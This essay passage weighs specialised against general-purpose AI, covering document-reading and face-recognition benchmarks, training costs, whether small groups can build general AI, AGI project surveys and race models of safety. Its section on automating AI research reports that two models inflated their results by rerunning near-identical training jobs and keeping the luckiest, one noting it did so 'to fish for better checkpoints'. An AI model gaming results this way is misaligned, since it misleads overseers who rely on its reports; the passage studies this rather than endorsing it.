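PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, a specialist that scored 96.3 on OmniDocBench, scored only 65.4 on PureDocBench, lower than every general-purpose model in the comparison. On CrossTabBench, which Alibaba made itself, the other specialists mostly failed to detect that a table continued. On *Dr. DocBench* (2026), a test of difficult documents, the specialist MinerU was best at tables, but GPT-5.5 made far fewer mistakes in the text, and the specialists usually could not follow a user's instructions.

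OvisOCR3 beat the best general-purpose model on all four tests, so specialisation still helps. But its developers built it from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small member of Alibaba's family of general-purpose models. They trained that model on about 72 million examples, then had it learn from five larger specialists, which they had also built from a Qwen model. On the English part of another test, OCRBench v2, the original small model scored 41.5 and OvisOCR3 scored 65.9. FinixDoc also started from a general-purpose Qwen model.

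It is also debatable whether OvisOCR3 is narrow. Xia and colleagues trained it not only to read pages but also to translate text in pictures, describe illustrations and answer questions about diagrams. Under the *International AI Safety Report*'s rule about adapted models, it still counts as general-purpose. Some of the strongest evidence for specialised OCR is therefore also evidence that general-purpose models are a good starting point for it.

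Cost matters as much as accuracy to a company with millions of pages to process. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 4,317 pages. It caps the score of a page with a serious error, such as 1,350 in place of 1,250, even if the rest is correct.

| System | Type | Score | Cost per page | Cost of a million pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaParse (Agentic Plus) | Document parser | 90.1 | 2.8 cents | $28,000 |
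| Claude Opus 5.5 | General-purpose | 85.7 | 6.5 cents | $65,000 |
| LlamaParse (Cost Effective) | Document parser | 84.6 | 0.4 cents | $4,000 |
| Gemini 4 (low setting) | General-purpose | 84.2 | 2.7 cents | $27,000 |

Doulcet and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, which makes LlamaParse, so they had an interest in the result. Claude read plain text better than LlamaParse, scoring 92.7 to its 90.3. About 3 points of LlamaParse's 4.4-point overall lead came from charts, where some systems did badly because by default they described a chart instead of extracting its numbers. LlamaParse's more expensive modes have also used general-purpose models for part of the work, so specialised software may not account for all of its top score.

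The cheapest version of LlamaParse is more impressive because it came within about a point of Claude for a sixteenth of the price. If a company spent $1 million developing a similar tool, the saving of 6.1 cents a page would repay the cost after about 16 million pages. A large insurer might process that many, but a museum with 5,000 pages of unusual ledgers would pay about $325 to use Claude and would not commission its own software. So specialised tools have an advantage in high-volume work, and general-purpose models in the many small jobs that nobody would build a tool for.

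### Recognising faces

Dedicated systems have a clearer lead in face recognition. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, gave openly available models that accept images pairs of photographs and asked whether both showed the same person. The best model was right 93.28 percent of the time on Labeled Faces in the Wild, the test used for DeepFace and FaceNet about a decade earlier. A dedicated network scored 99.83 percent. On an ageing test that paired photographs taken decades apart, a general model scored 66 percent and a dedicated network 98 percent, while guessing would score 50 percent.

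Licences kept Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel from testing commercial models, which might have done better. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini averaged 90 percent accuracy on a different set of faces, ranging from 80.1 percent for Asian women to 94.5 percent for Black women and white men.

Newer general-purpose models are catching up with specialised systems, but mainly where the standard is lower. Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026) compared Google's Gemma 4 with dedicated systems, including AdaFace, on 200,000 pairs of photographs in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*. Gemma and AdaFace missed similar shares of the true matches when the threshold let 0.1 percent of pairs of different people pass as matches. When it let only 0.01 percent pass, Gemma missed 21.4 percent of the true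 matches and AdaFace missed about 6.1 percent.

The stricter limit matters for large searches. If the police compare one face with a million strangers, a false match rate of 0.1 percent produces about 1,000 wrong names, and 0.01 percent produces about 100. A dedicated system is also faster, because it only compares stored lists of numbers, which takes very little computation. A model like Gemma, used as in this test, would have to examine a million pairs of pictures, so it would be impractical for such a search even if it were equally accurate.

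General-purpose models can still contribute. Estrada-Real and colleagues gave a third model the photographs and the scores and explanations from two others, and this combination was more accurate than the dedicated systems. They also cite *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025), in which a version of CLIP found 81.7 percent of the true matches at the 0.01 percent limit and AdaFace found 77.3 percent. CLIP did better when the photographs were less tightly cropped, so hair, clothing or background may have helped it. These would be less useful at a border crossing, where the passport photograph might be nine years old.

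Further training on faces also helps general-purpose models. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), FaceLLM, which is built from the general-purpose model InternVL3, had the lowest error on one standard test, at 5.1 percent, compared with 10.4 percent for the next best model. But AdaFace and similar networks are not derived from language models, so face recognition is better evidence than OCR that a narrow technology can stay ahead on its own.

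### Translation, mathematics and proteins

In translation, by contrast, general-purpose models now rank among the best systems. At WMT, the annual competition for translation systems, human judges in 2024 placed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the top group for 9 of 11 language pairs. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best in most of the pairs that people judged. Automatic scoring that year favoured a specialised system from Tencent, which came first in 30 of the 31 pairs it entered, but training can raise automatic scores by more than it improves the translations. Tencent also built that system from its general-purpose Hunyuan model.

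This is a problem for Drexler's argument, because translation was his main example of a service that could have broad knowledge and still do only one thing. He was right that broad knowledge would help, but companies found it easier to train one model with that knowledge and sell it for many purposes than to confine it to translating. Although most of the money went elsewhere, a bounded translator is still possible, and a phone without an internet connection may well use one.

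In competition mathematics, a partly specialised approach did well first, and general-purpose models overtook it within a year. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the system spent up to three days on some of them. In 2025, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, enough for gold. They worked from the ordinary wording of the problems and within the contest's time limit. Neither company published its costs, so it is hard to say which approach was cheaper.

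AlphaProof also depended on a general-purpose model. DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate large numbers of problems from ordinary language into Lean, which gave AlphaProof enough material to practise on. Lean's proof checker is a narrow tool that has outlasted the specialised system for finding proofs. It is still useful because a general-purpose model can write a proof in Lean and use the checker to confirm that every step is valid.

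Goldfeder and colleagues cite protein structure prediction, which is the best example for their case. In a 2020 competition, AlphaFold 2 typically placed the backbone of a protein within about 1 ångström of its true position, which is less than the width of an atom. The next best method was off by 2.8 ångströms. Web pages contain little that would teach a language model to do this. AlphaFold's developers relied on protein sequences and on structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and they designed the network to output positions in three dimensions. A chatbot is more useful for running AlphaFold and explaining the result than for replacing it. But AlphaFold 2 is only partly independent of language research, because it relies heavily on attention, a method from machine translation.

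### Whether specialised systems have slowed investment in general ones

Specialised systems do best where there is a huge amount of identical work, where even rare errors cause serious problems, or where the task needs data that ordinary text and pictures don't provide. Searching millions of faces meets all three conditions, and reading millions of invoices meets the first two. These are large markets. A company selling a general-purpose model only for reading invoices would have trouble competing.

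Specialised tools have probably taken some sales from the developers of general-purpose models, since reading a page costs 0.4 cents with a specialised tool and 6.5 cents with Anthropic's model. But this hasn't visibly discouraged investors. Technology companies increased their spending on data centres to hundreds of billions of dollars a year while specialised models were still winning on OmniDocBench. Investors hope that general-purpose models will take over flexible work such as programming, research and office administration, where a specialised tool is no substitute. If that hope is realistic, losing the invoice market matters little.

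Many companies also profit from both kinds of system. Alibaba develops Qwen and builds document readers from it, so improving Qwen can lead to a better reader. Google owns both AlphaFold and Gemini. For companies like these, a successful specialised product can be a reason to spend more on the general-purpose model it is built on. However, OvisOCR3 needed only a very small general-purpose model to start from, so demand for document readers could justify developing models of that size but not trying to build AGI.

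Good specialised tools can make general-purpose models more attractive. An agent that can run AlphaFold, check a proof in Lean and send invoices to a low-cost document-reading model is worth more than one that must do everything itself. This is close to Drexler's picture of many services working together, except that a general-purpose model now often coordinates them. So far, customers have mostly bought both kinds of system. If specialised systems were removing the demand for general ones, we would expect customers to cancel their general-purpose subscriptions once they had enough good tools.

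## Whether a small group can build general AI

A careless minority can decide the outcome only if it can build general AI. Whether a small group could do that depends on whether "small" refers to its number of people, its money or its share of the field. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 has 31 authors, about one for every 5,300 people on O'Donovan and colleagues' list of AI authors. But *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that renting the computers to train GPT-3 would have cost at least $4.6 million. Microsoft had also invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

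Every AI project is a small share of the field, so being a small share does not by itself keep a group from succeeding. The fact that most AI research is harmless is therefore reassuring only if small groups lack the people or money to build general AI.

### Whether insights or details matter more

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is slang for an AI suddenly improving itself.) Yudkowsky expected that a few deep insights into how intelligence works could put one project far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought progress needed a great many separate improvements, more than a small team could make alone.

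Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to improve one another. Eventually its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. The inventor Douglas Engelbart came closer than anyone to trying this. In 1962 he proposed a set of computer tools that would speed up their own improvement, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. His team was years ahead of its time, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have saved it. Most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

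Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because his team lacked "recursivity", Yudkowsky's term for the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability to compete. Better tools did not change the brains of Engelbart's team, whereas an AI might improve the part of itself that does the inventing.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Its lead tends to be large if quality depends on a few crucial choices. The lead shrinks if quality depends on many minor choices, if competitors can copy one another, or if they need each other's products. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added other conditions, such as how differently the competitors are designed. They mostly agreed about what would let a small team win but disagreed about whether AI would meet those conditions.

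In a later post that Tomasik quotes, Hanson argued that a project with a general advantage in learning would have to be better at "hundreds of specific kinds of learning", which is very hard for a small team. Tomasik also quotes Anders Sandberg, who studies future technologies, as saying that people have to specialise as knowledge grows, so a project needs experts in many areas and has a minimum size. A small group can hire the experts it lacks, but then it is no longer small.

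Language models have since provided some evidence on both sides. Hanson's claim about hundreds of kinds of learning looks wrong, or at least much too strong, because developers got translation, arithmetic and programming out of one training procedure. But no single insight was enough. The Transformer appeared in 2017, and developers needed years of work on data, software and larger models before anyone had a useful general-purpose assistant.

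Sandberg was right that these projects need many kinds of expertise, but the experts don't all have to work in the same place. The team that built GPT-3 took attention from published research, used other people's software, and bought or rented the rest, including its chips. If the thousands of small insights Hanson describes are already public, a small team only has to supply the last few. Many of those insights came from narrow AI, which has therefore probably made small AGI projects more feasible.

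### Two guesses from 2011

In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers who created Skype, discussed by phone whether the Singularity Institute's research on safe AI would turn out to be useful. Dario Amodei, then a young scientist, joined the call and suggested that "Google or Facebook or someone in that area" might within a few years have insights that changed everyone's picture of intelligent systems, according to the edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn thought this unlikely, except possibly at Google, which he said was working on AGI. He would look instead to "neuroscientists and AGI startups".

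Tallinn and Amodei were guessing where important new ideas would come from, not who would build AGI, and both were partly right. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, was an AGI startup led by a neuroscientist, Demis Hassabis. Tallinn was an early investor and may well have had it in mind. But Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google's own researchers published the Transformer. Amodei, who had pointed to the big companies, later helped lead the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, both AGI startups.

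Karnofsky proposed a way to tell whether a small team was ahead. If the Singularity Institute had unique insights into AGI, he said, it should be able to turn some of them into commercial products in harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation. Tallinn agreed that this was an obvious tactic for a commercial startup, but he cared about the final result, not by-products. Karnofsky's test seems a good test of any claim to have a better general method, since such a method should also do well on narrow tasks. It works less well as a warning, because a team that wants to keep its lead secret can choose not to sell anything.

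### DeepMind, OpenAI and DeepSeek

DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, said they wanted to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. In December 2013, seven of the company's researchers described a program that had learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen image and the score. It beat an expert human player at three of them. The following month Google agreed to buy the company, which had fewer than a hundred employees, for a reported £400 million.

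DeepMind did its most expensive work after the sale. In 2019 it lost £477 million, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. Few independent startups could have survived losses that large. A small group can develop an important method, as DeepMind did, but it may soon need a rich owner.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with about ten technical staff. Its founders wanted to develop AI that would benefit humanity, and its 2018 charter made AGI the explicit goal. Supporters had pledged $1 billion, but donations came to about $130 million. OpenAI's leaders decided that they would need billions, mostly for computing power, and in 2019 they set up a company that could take money from investors. According to *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, 2022), OpenAI had only 150 employees when Microsoft invested $1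 billion in it, and an even smaller team developed GPT-3.

Counting authors may even exaggerate the size of that team. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford, had to guess how much time the people named on such papers had spent on the work. Their middle estimate was a fifth of a full-time job, which means GPT-3's 31 authors did the work of about six full-time people. The guess is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 80 percent, but even 80 percent would equal only 25 full-time people. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, three years later, credits about 280 people, so Sandberg's minimum team size seems to rise as the systems become more complicated.

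DeepSeek is the best recent example of a small group that came close to the leaders. Liang Wenfeng, who had made a fortune running the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in 2023 to work on AGI. Newspapers reported that it had fewer than 200 employees in early 2025. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used model that reasoned at length before answering. DeepSeek released a rival, R1, about four months later. Such a short gap is hard to explain if the leader's advantage rests on insights that others cannot quickly reproduce, and it supports Hanson's view that competitors learn from each other.

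DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, whose low cost made headlines. According to the company, V3's final training took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek states in its report that this figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips. Many people nevertheless took it for the cost of building the model.

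Cottier and colleagues offer a way to estimate some of the missing costs. They judged that all the computing behind a model, including failed attempts, costs 1.2 to 4 times as much as the final run. For V3 that would be $7 million to $22 million. For four well-known models, they also put research staff, including their shares in the company, at 29 to 49 percent of the total cost. DeepSeek's salaries were probably lower than OpenAI's, but it still had almost 200 people to pay.

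The hardware is a bigger omission. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips. If each cost $30,000, a plausible price for that type, the chips alone came to about $61 million. High-Flyer also bought about 10,000 older chips before the United States restricted exports, which gave Liang's researchers hardware to learn on. So a group with $6 million and no computers could not simply have done the same. DeepSeek had a small staff and much less money than its American rivals, but it had a wealthy founder and far more hardware than most university laboratories.

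Investors can also give a very small group a lot of money. Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, left OpenAI in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. Within three months, the company had raised $1 billion with about ten employees.

### The rising cost of the largest models

A developer can reuse its chips for later models, so Cottier and colleagues count only the value that the chips lose during a training run as the hardware cost of that run. They estimate that chips lose about 28 percent of their value in a year, so a three-month run uses up about 8 percent of what the hardware was worth at the start.

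By this method, and including electricity, GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million, but buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. The $40 million figure is more useful for a company that already has a data centre. A new group has to raise the $800 million or persuade an owner of such hardware to rent it out.

Since 2016, the cost of training the largest models has grown about 2.4-fold a year. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues projected from this trend that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. They also quoted Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, who thought developers would spend that much sooner.

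The computing used to train notable models has grown faster than its cost, because chips have improved. Our World in Data, a statistics website, puts the growth at about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Its training took about 940 septillion calculations (940 followed by 24 zeros), roughly 3,000 times as many as GPT-3's. The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. But about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so other developers may also belong near the top.

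According to Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of this presumably pays for answering customers' questions, but a group with little money almost certainly couldn't afford even a small fraction of it. Anthropic was a startup with a handful of founders in 2021. The groups that now lead the field all started with small staffs or belong to companies that bought or hired such groups, and none of them is small today.

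### The falling cost of catching up

Although the largest models are getting more expensive, any given level of ability is getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's calculations of the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

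Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by a factor of about 75 a year. Two years later, they fall by a factor of 4.7 a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than better technology.

These are prices for using models that are already trained. They matter a lot to a small group that wants to use a capable AI, but they don't show what it would cost to build one.

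Pilz and colleagues studied the cost of training. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a network to recognise objects in photographs with 93 percent accuracy, and by 2021 it cost $5. In 2022 a company called Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the original price. They express the reason in a short formula:

performance = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on compute, fₕ converts that money into a number of calculations, and fₐ converts the calculations into performance. Better chips improve fₕ and better training methods improve fₐ. Both improvements let a developer reach the same performance for less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and get more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. Small groups benefit from cheaper access, but large groups benefit from the same progress and start with more money.

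As a rough illustration, suppose that today's best model costs $1 billion to train. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, and that the computing needed for image recognition has halved every nine months as methods improved. If both trends applied to general-purpose models, the cost of training an equally capable model would fall about 3.6-fold a year. The last column assumes that the leader's spending keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, as it has in the past.

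| Years from now | Cost of matching today's best model | Leader's spending on its newest model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $280 million | $2.4 billion |
| 2 | $79 million | $5.8 billion |
| 3 | $22 million | $14 billion |
| 4 | $6 million | $33 billion |

A group with $10 million could match today's best model in a little under four years. By then the group would be even further behind the leader, which would be spending more than 2,000 times as much, up from 100 times as much today.

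The table is based on the assumption that everyone learns about improvements at the same time. Leading companies employ many talented researchers and can keep their discoveries secret, which would slow followers down. But a developer may publish a model's weights, as DeepSeek does, so that nobody else needs to pay for the training. Spies or thieves might also copy a model that its developer meant to keep private. In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI reported that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. That is much less than four years, although scoring well on the usual tests may be easier than matching everything a leading model can do.

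Leaders lose their advantage if a task has a ceiling on performance. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, where programs are already so accurate that extra spending barely improves them, so a small firm can sell a good digit reader. General AI has no obvious ceiling near the present level, so the leaders' money should keep them ahead for longer than it would in OCR.

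If this is right, a dangerous new ability will probably appear first at a company with billions to spend and reach much smaller groups later. A careless group without much money is therefore unlikely to be the first to build AGI. It could still cause a catastrophe later if a single system can do that much harm. Pilz and colleagues think the large developers could use the delay to build defences, for instance by finding and fixing weaknesses in software. They are less hopeful about biology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

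The argument would fail if someone discovered a method that made compute far less important. Yudkowsky expected something like that in 2008, and nobody can rule it out. But the leading companies could use such a method too once they learned of it, and they have far more hardware to run it on. To stay ahead, the discoverers would have to keep it secret or use it very quickly.

### Whether AI agents can replace staff

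A group might also stay small by having AI agents do the work of employees. In 2026, Anthropic showed that one person can direct a very large technical project. Andrew Wiles published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, but nobody had translated the whole argument into a form that a computer could check. Mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London had started on this in 2024 and expected it to take years. According to Anthropic, dozens of copies of its model Claude finished the translation in 11 days, writing 13 million lines in the formal language Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

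Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, gave only occasional instructions about priorities, such as which theorem to finish soon. By human standards, one person had done the work of a large research group. But the project also depended on other people's work. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which others, so that an agent can see what to prove next. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, names four people who built the platform, including Peng. The agents also relied on Lean's public library of mathematics and on a published version of Wiles's argument.

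The project used about six billion tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word). At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, that would cost $150,000, less than the salary of one senior engineer. Anthropic also reports a smaller experiment that is arguably more relevant to small groups. Its researchers used three ordinary paid subscriptions to run agents that formalised a theorem about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes in three days.

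Checking a known proof suits AI agents unusually well. The goal is exact, the route is largely known, and Lean rejects any wrong step, so the agents can retry as often as needed without anyone reading their work. Anthropic itself says the novelty was in the checking, unlike in recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. AI research has no equivalent of Lean. An experiment can seem to work because of luck, and a new idea can be useless.

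Epoch AI tested this kind of research directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way to train a language model. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time and had no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method. Sol achieved at most 35 percent of the human method's improvement, which Owen and Bye reduced to 15 percent after correcting for the slowness of Sol's method. Fable 5 came up with nothing useful.

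Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A small group that hoped to replace skilled people with agents like these would still need people good enough to catch such tricks.

This was a single task with one human paper for comparison, so it cannot show how well agents would do at AI research in general. Owen and Bye also stress that models have improved extremely quickly. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, did better, but it seems to have remembered the paper. It still did not match the human result, which suggests that the models had trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

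Companies' own figures are more encouraging. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. The agents are good at monitoring training runs but fail three quarters of the difficult programming tasks involved in running models efficiently. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from rather vague instructions. It also reports Anthropic's statement that humans make less than 10 percent of the decisions about direction in its research. These companies have an interest in making their models sound capable, and a few human decisions may matter more than all the others.

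Results on ordinary office work are similar. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models scored 65 percent on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects. Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that none of the six models it tested in November, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it expects of an employee. So agents can already do a lot of a small team's work, but a team made up only of agents would probably not get very far on a new problem.

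Agents also cost money. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation now logs 3.1 working days of agent effort for every eight hours of human work, which is a measure of effort, not results. The top tenth of its researchers by usage each use more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day at customer prices, and Udinmwen reports a top figure of $23,000. Cottier and colleagues put the typical pay of an AI researcher at $330,000 a year, or about $1,300 per working day. A heavy user's agents would therefore cost an outside group more than five times as much as the researcher directing them.

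OpenAI runs its own models and pays less to use them than its customers do. Ten people elsewhere who used agents this heavily would spend about $17.5 million a year on them, not counting the cost of training their own model. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, the same work would cost them about $1.3 million the following year.

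## How much care the groups pursuing general AI take

A group building general AI can care about safety and still do too little, because it is competing with others or underestimates the danger. People who worry about a careless minority imagine a group that builds general AI without regard for safety, though few groups would describe themselves that way.

### Counting AGI projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research organisation, has twice tried to list every active AGI project and record how much attention each one paid to safety. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72, across 37 countries.

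Most of the increase came from a better search. For the second survey, the researchers also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They worked out that at least 70 projects had existed in 2017, and that 57 of them were still active three years later.

The researchers used only published information, mainly in English. They left out groups that worked only on deep learning, unless those groups openly said they wanted to build AGI. They called a project "active" on safety if it made a dedicated effort, "moderate" if it acknowledged the problem without working on it, and "dismissive" if it argued that the concern was misguided.

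| Attitude to AGI safety | Projects in 2017 (revised count) | Projects in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 4 | 4 |
| No information | 39 | 38 |

Fitzgerald and colleagues found that only a quarter of the general AI projects in their 2020 survey were active on safety. Very few projects openly dismissed it, but the researchers could find no public position for more than half. They thought this strongly suggested widespread neglect, though they acknowledged some projects might work on safety privately.

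Many of the silent projects were probably too small to be dangerous. Of the 72 projects, 30 had about five full-time staff or fewer, and the smallest seemed to be one person's hobby. Only four had about 50 or more. Two of those, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were academic efforts to simulate brains. The other two were DeepMind and OpenAI, which collaborated on AGI safety research. So the field looks more careless when measured by number of projects than by staff or money.

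In 2017, Baum found that corporate projects were more likely than academic ones to be active on safety, even though companies have a financial reason to hurry. Academics tended to treat AGI as an intellectual problem and said little about its effects on society.

The 2020 figures support this only weakly. Of the 42 purely corporate projects, 19 (45 percent) were active or moderate, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones (38 percent). If one more of those 13 had been active or moderate, the academic share would have been higher. Acknowledging a risk also takes little effort. Two of the companies new to the 2020 survey mentioned possible dangers, then dismissed them as implausible if developers built AGI correctly.

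A survey of public information also misses groups that keep their work hidden. Fitzgerald and colleagues found six projects that had been active in 2017 but had no public presence until later, and guessed that about as many were undetected in 2020.

These surveys are now mostly of historical interest. Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not exist when the researchers collected their data, and a careful search of Alibaba and Amazon found no AGI project at either. The closest thing to a current count is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading companies. Only three of the nine had a project on the 2020 list. The index doesn't cover smaller groups, so it doesn't show how many of them are trying to build AGI or how careful they are.

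### Why a group that cares may still cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which every team wants to avoid a disaster. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

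Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.6, while team B has 0.7 and 0.4. A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.3. B wins despite being less capable, and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If B had taken the same precautions as A, A would have won and the risk would have been 40 percent.

In the model, each team chooses how much safety to adopt based on its payoffs. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The variable e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

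Now suppose two teams with e = 1 each have a capability between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own or its rival's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 percent. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so its expected payoff rises by about 0.008. But the cut also makes disaster slightly more likely in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers that payoff by 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, so both teams have a reason to cut safety.

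Both teams stop cutting safety at 0.5, where a further cut would lose as much as it gained. The risk of disaster is then 50 percent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen total safety. Both would prefer that outcome, but neither can bring it about alone.

With n teams and capabilities between 0 and μ, the general result is:

s = μ / (e × n), or 1 if that comes to more than 1

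The table gives the risk of disaster for μ = 1, using the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk. Teams take the most care when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has more reason to hurry. AI developers today can see one another's scores on public tests, so their situation is closer to one where every team's capability is known than to the safest case.

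Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. In that case, at μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak enough to skimp on precautions.

Narrow work could therefore also reduce the risk by drawing teams out of the race. If three of five bitter rivals left and nobody knew any team's capability, the risk would fall from 80 to 50 percent, even if the three were as careful as the two that stayed. In the earlier example of a first-mover effect, losing careful groups raised the risk because the groups that stayed did not change their behaviour.

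Nobody can measure μ or e for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that only the first AI matters, that all teams are equally hostile, and that precautions never help a team to win. In practice, customers want reliable products, so some safety work pays for itself. People who thought extinction was far worse than losing to a competitor would skip fewer precautions than teams with e = 1.

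AGI researchers reasoned similarly before anyone published the model. Commenting on a 2008 blog post by Yudkowsky, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, wrote that making AI friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who insisted on solving safety first was unlikely to build AGI before others did.

The post itself, Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), had already addressed this argument. Yudkowsky suspected that researchers who made it feared losing to a rival but did not really believe that their own mistake could kill everyone. In 2002, he had realised that the AI designs he proposed in 1997, though well-meant, would have been disastrous if they had worked. He concluded that he was "not being graded on a curve", meaning that even the most careful project can be too careless to avoid a catastrophe.

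### Why the most optimistic group acts first

Groups with good intentions can take too much risk even when they are not in a race. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) considered several people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take a particular action alone. Each estimates whether the action would do more good than harm. If it would actually be harmful, the person most likely to go ahead is the one who most overestimates its value.

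One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have released rabbits but had not. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

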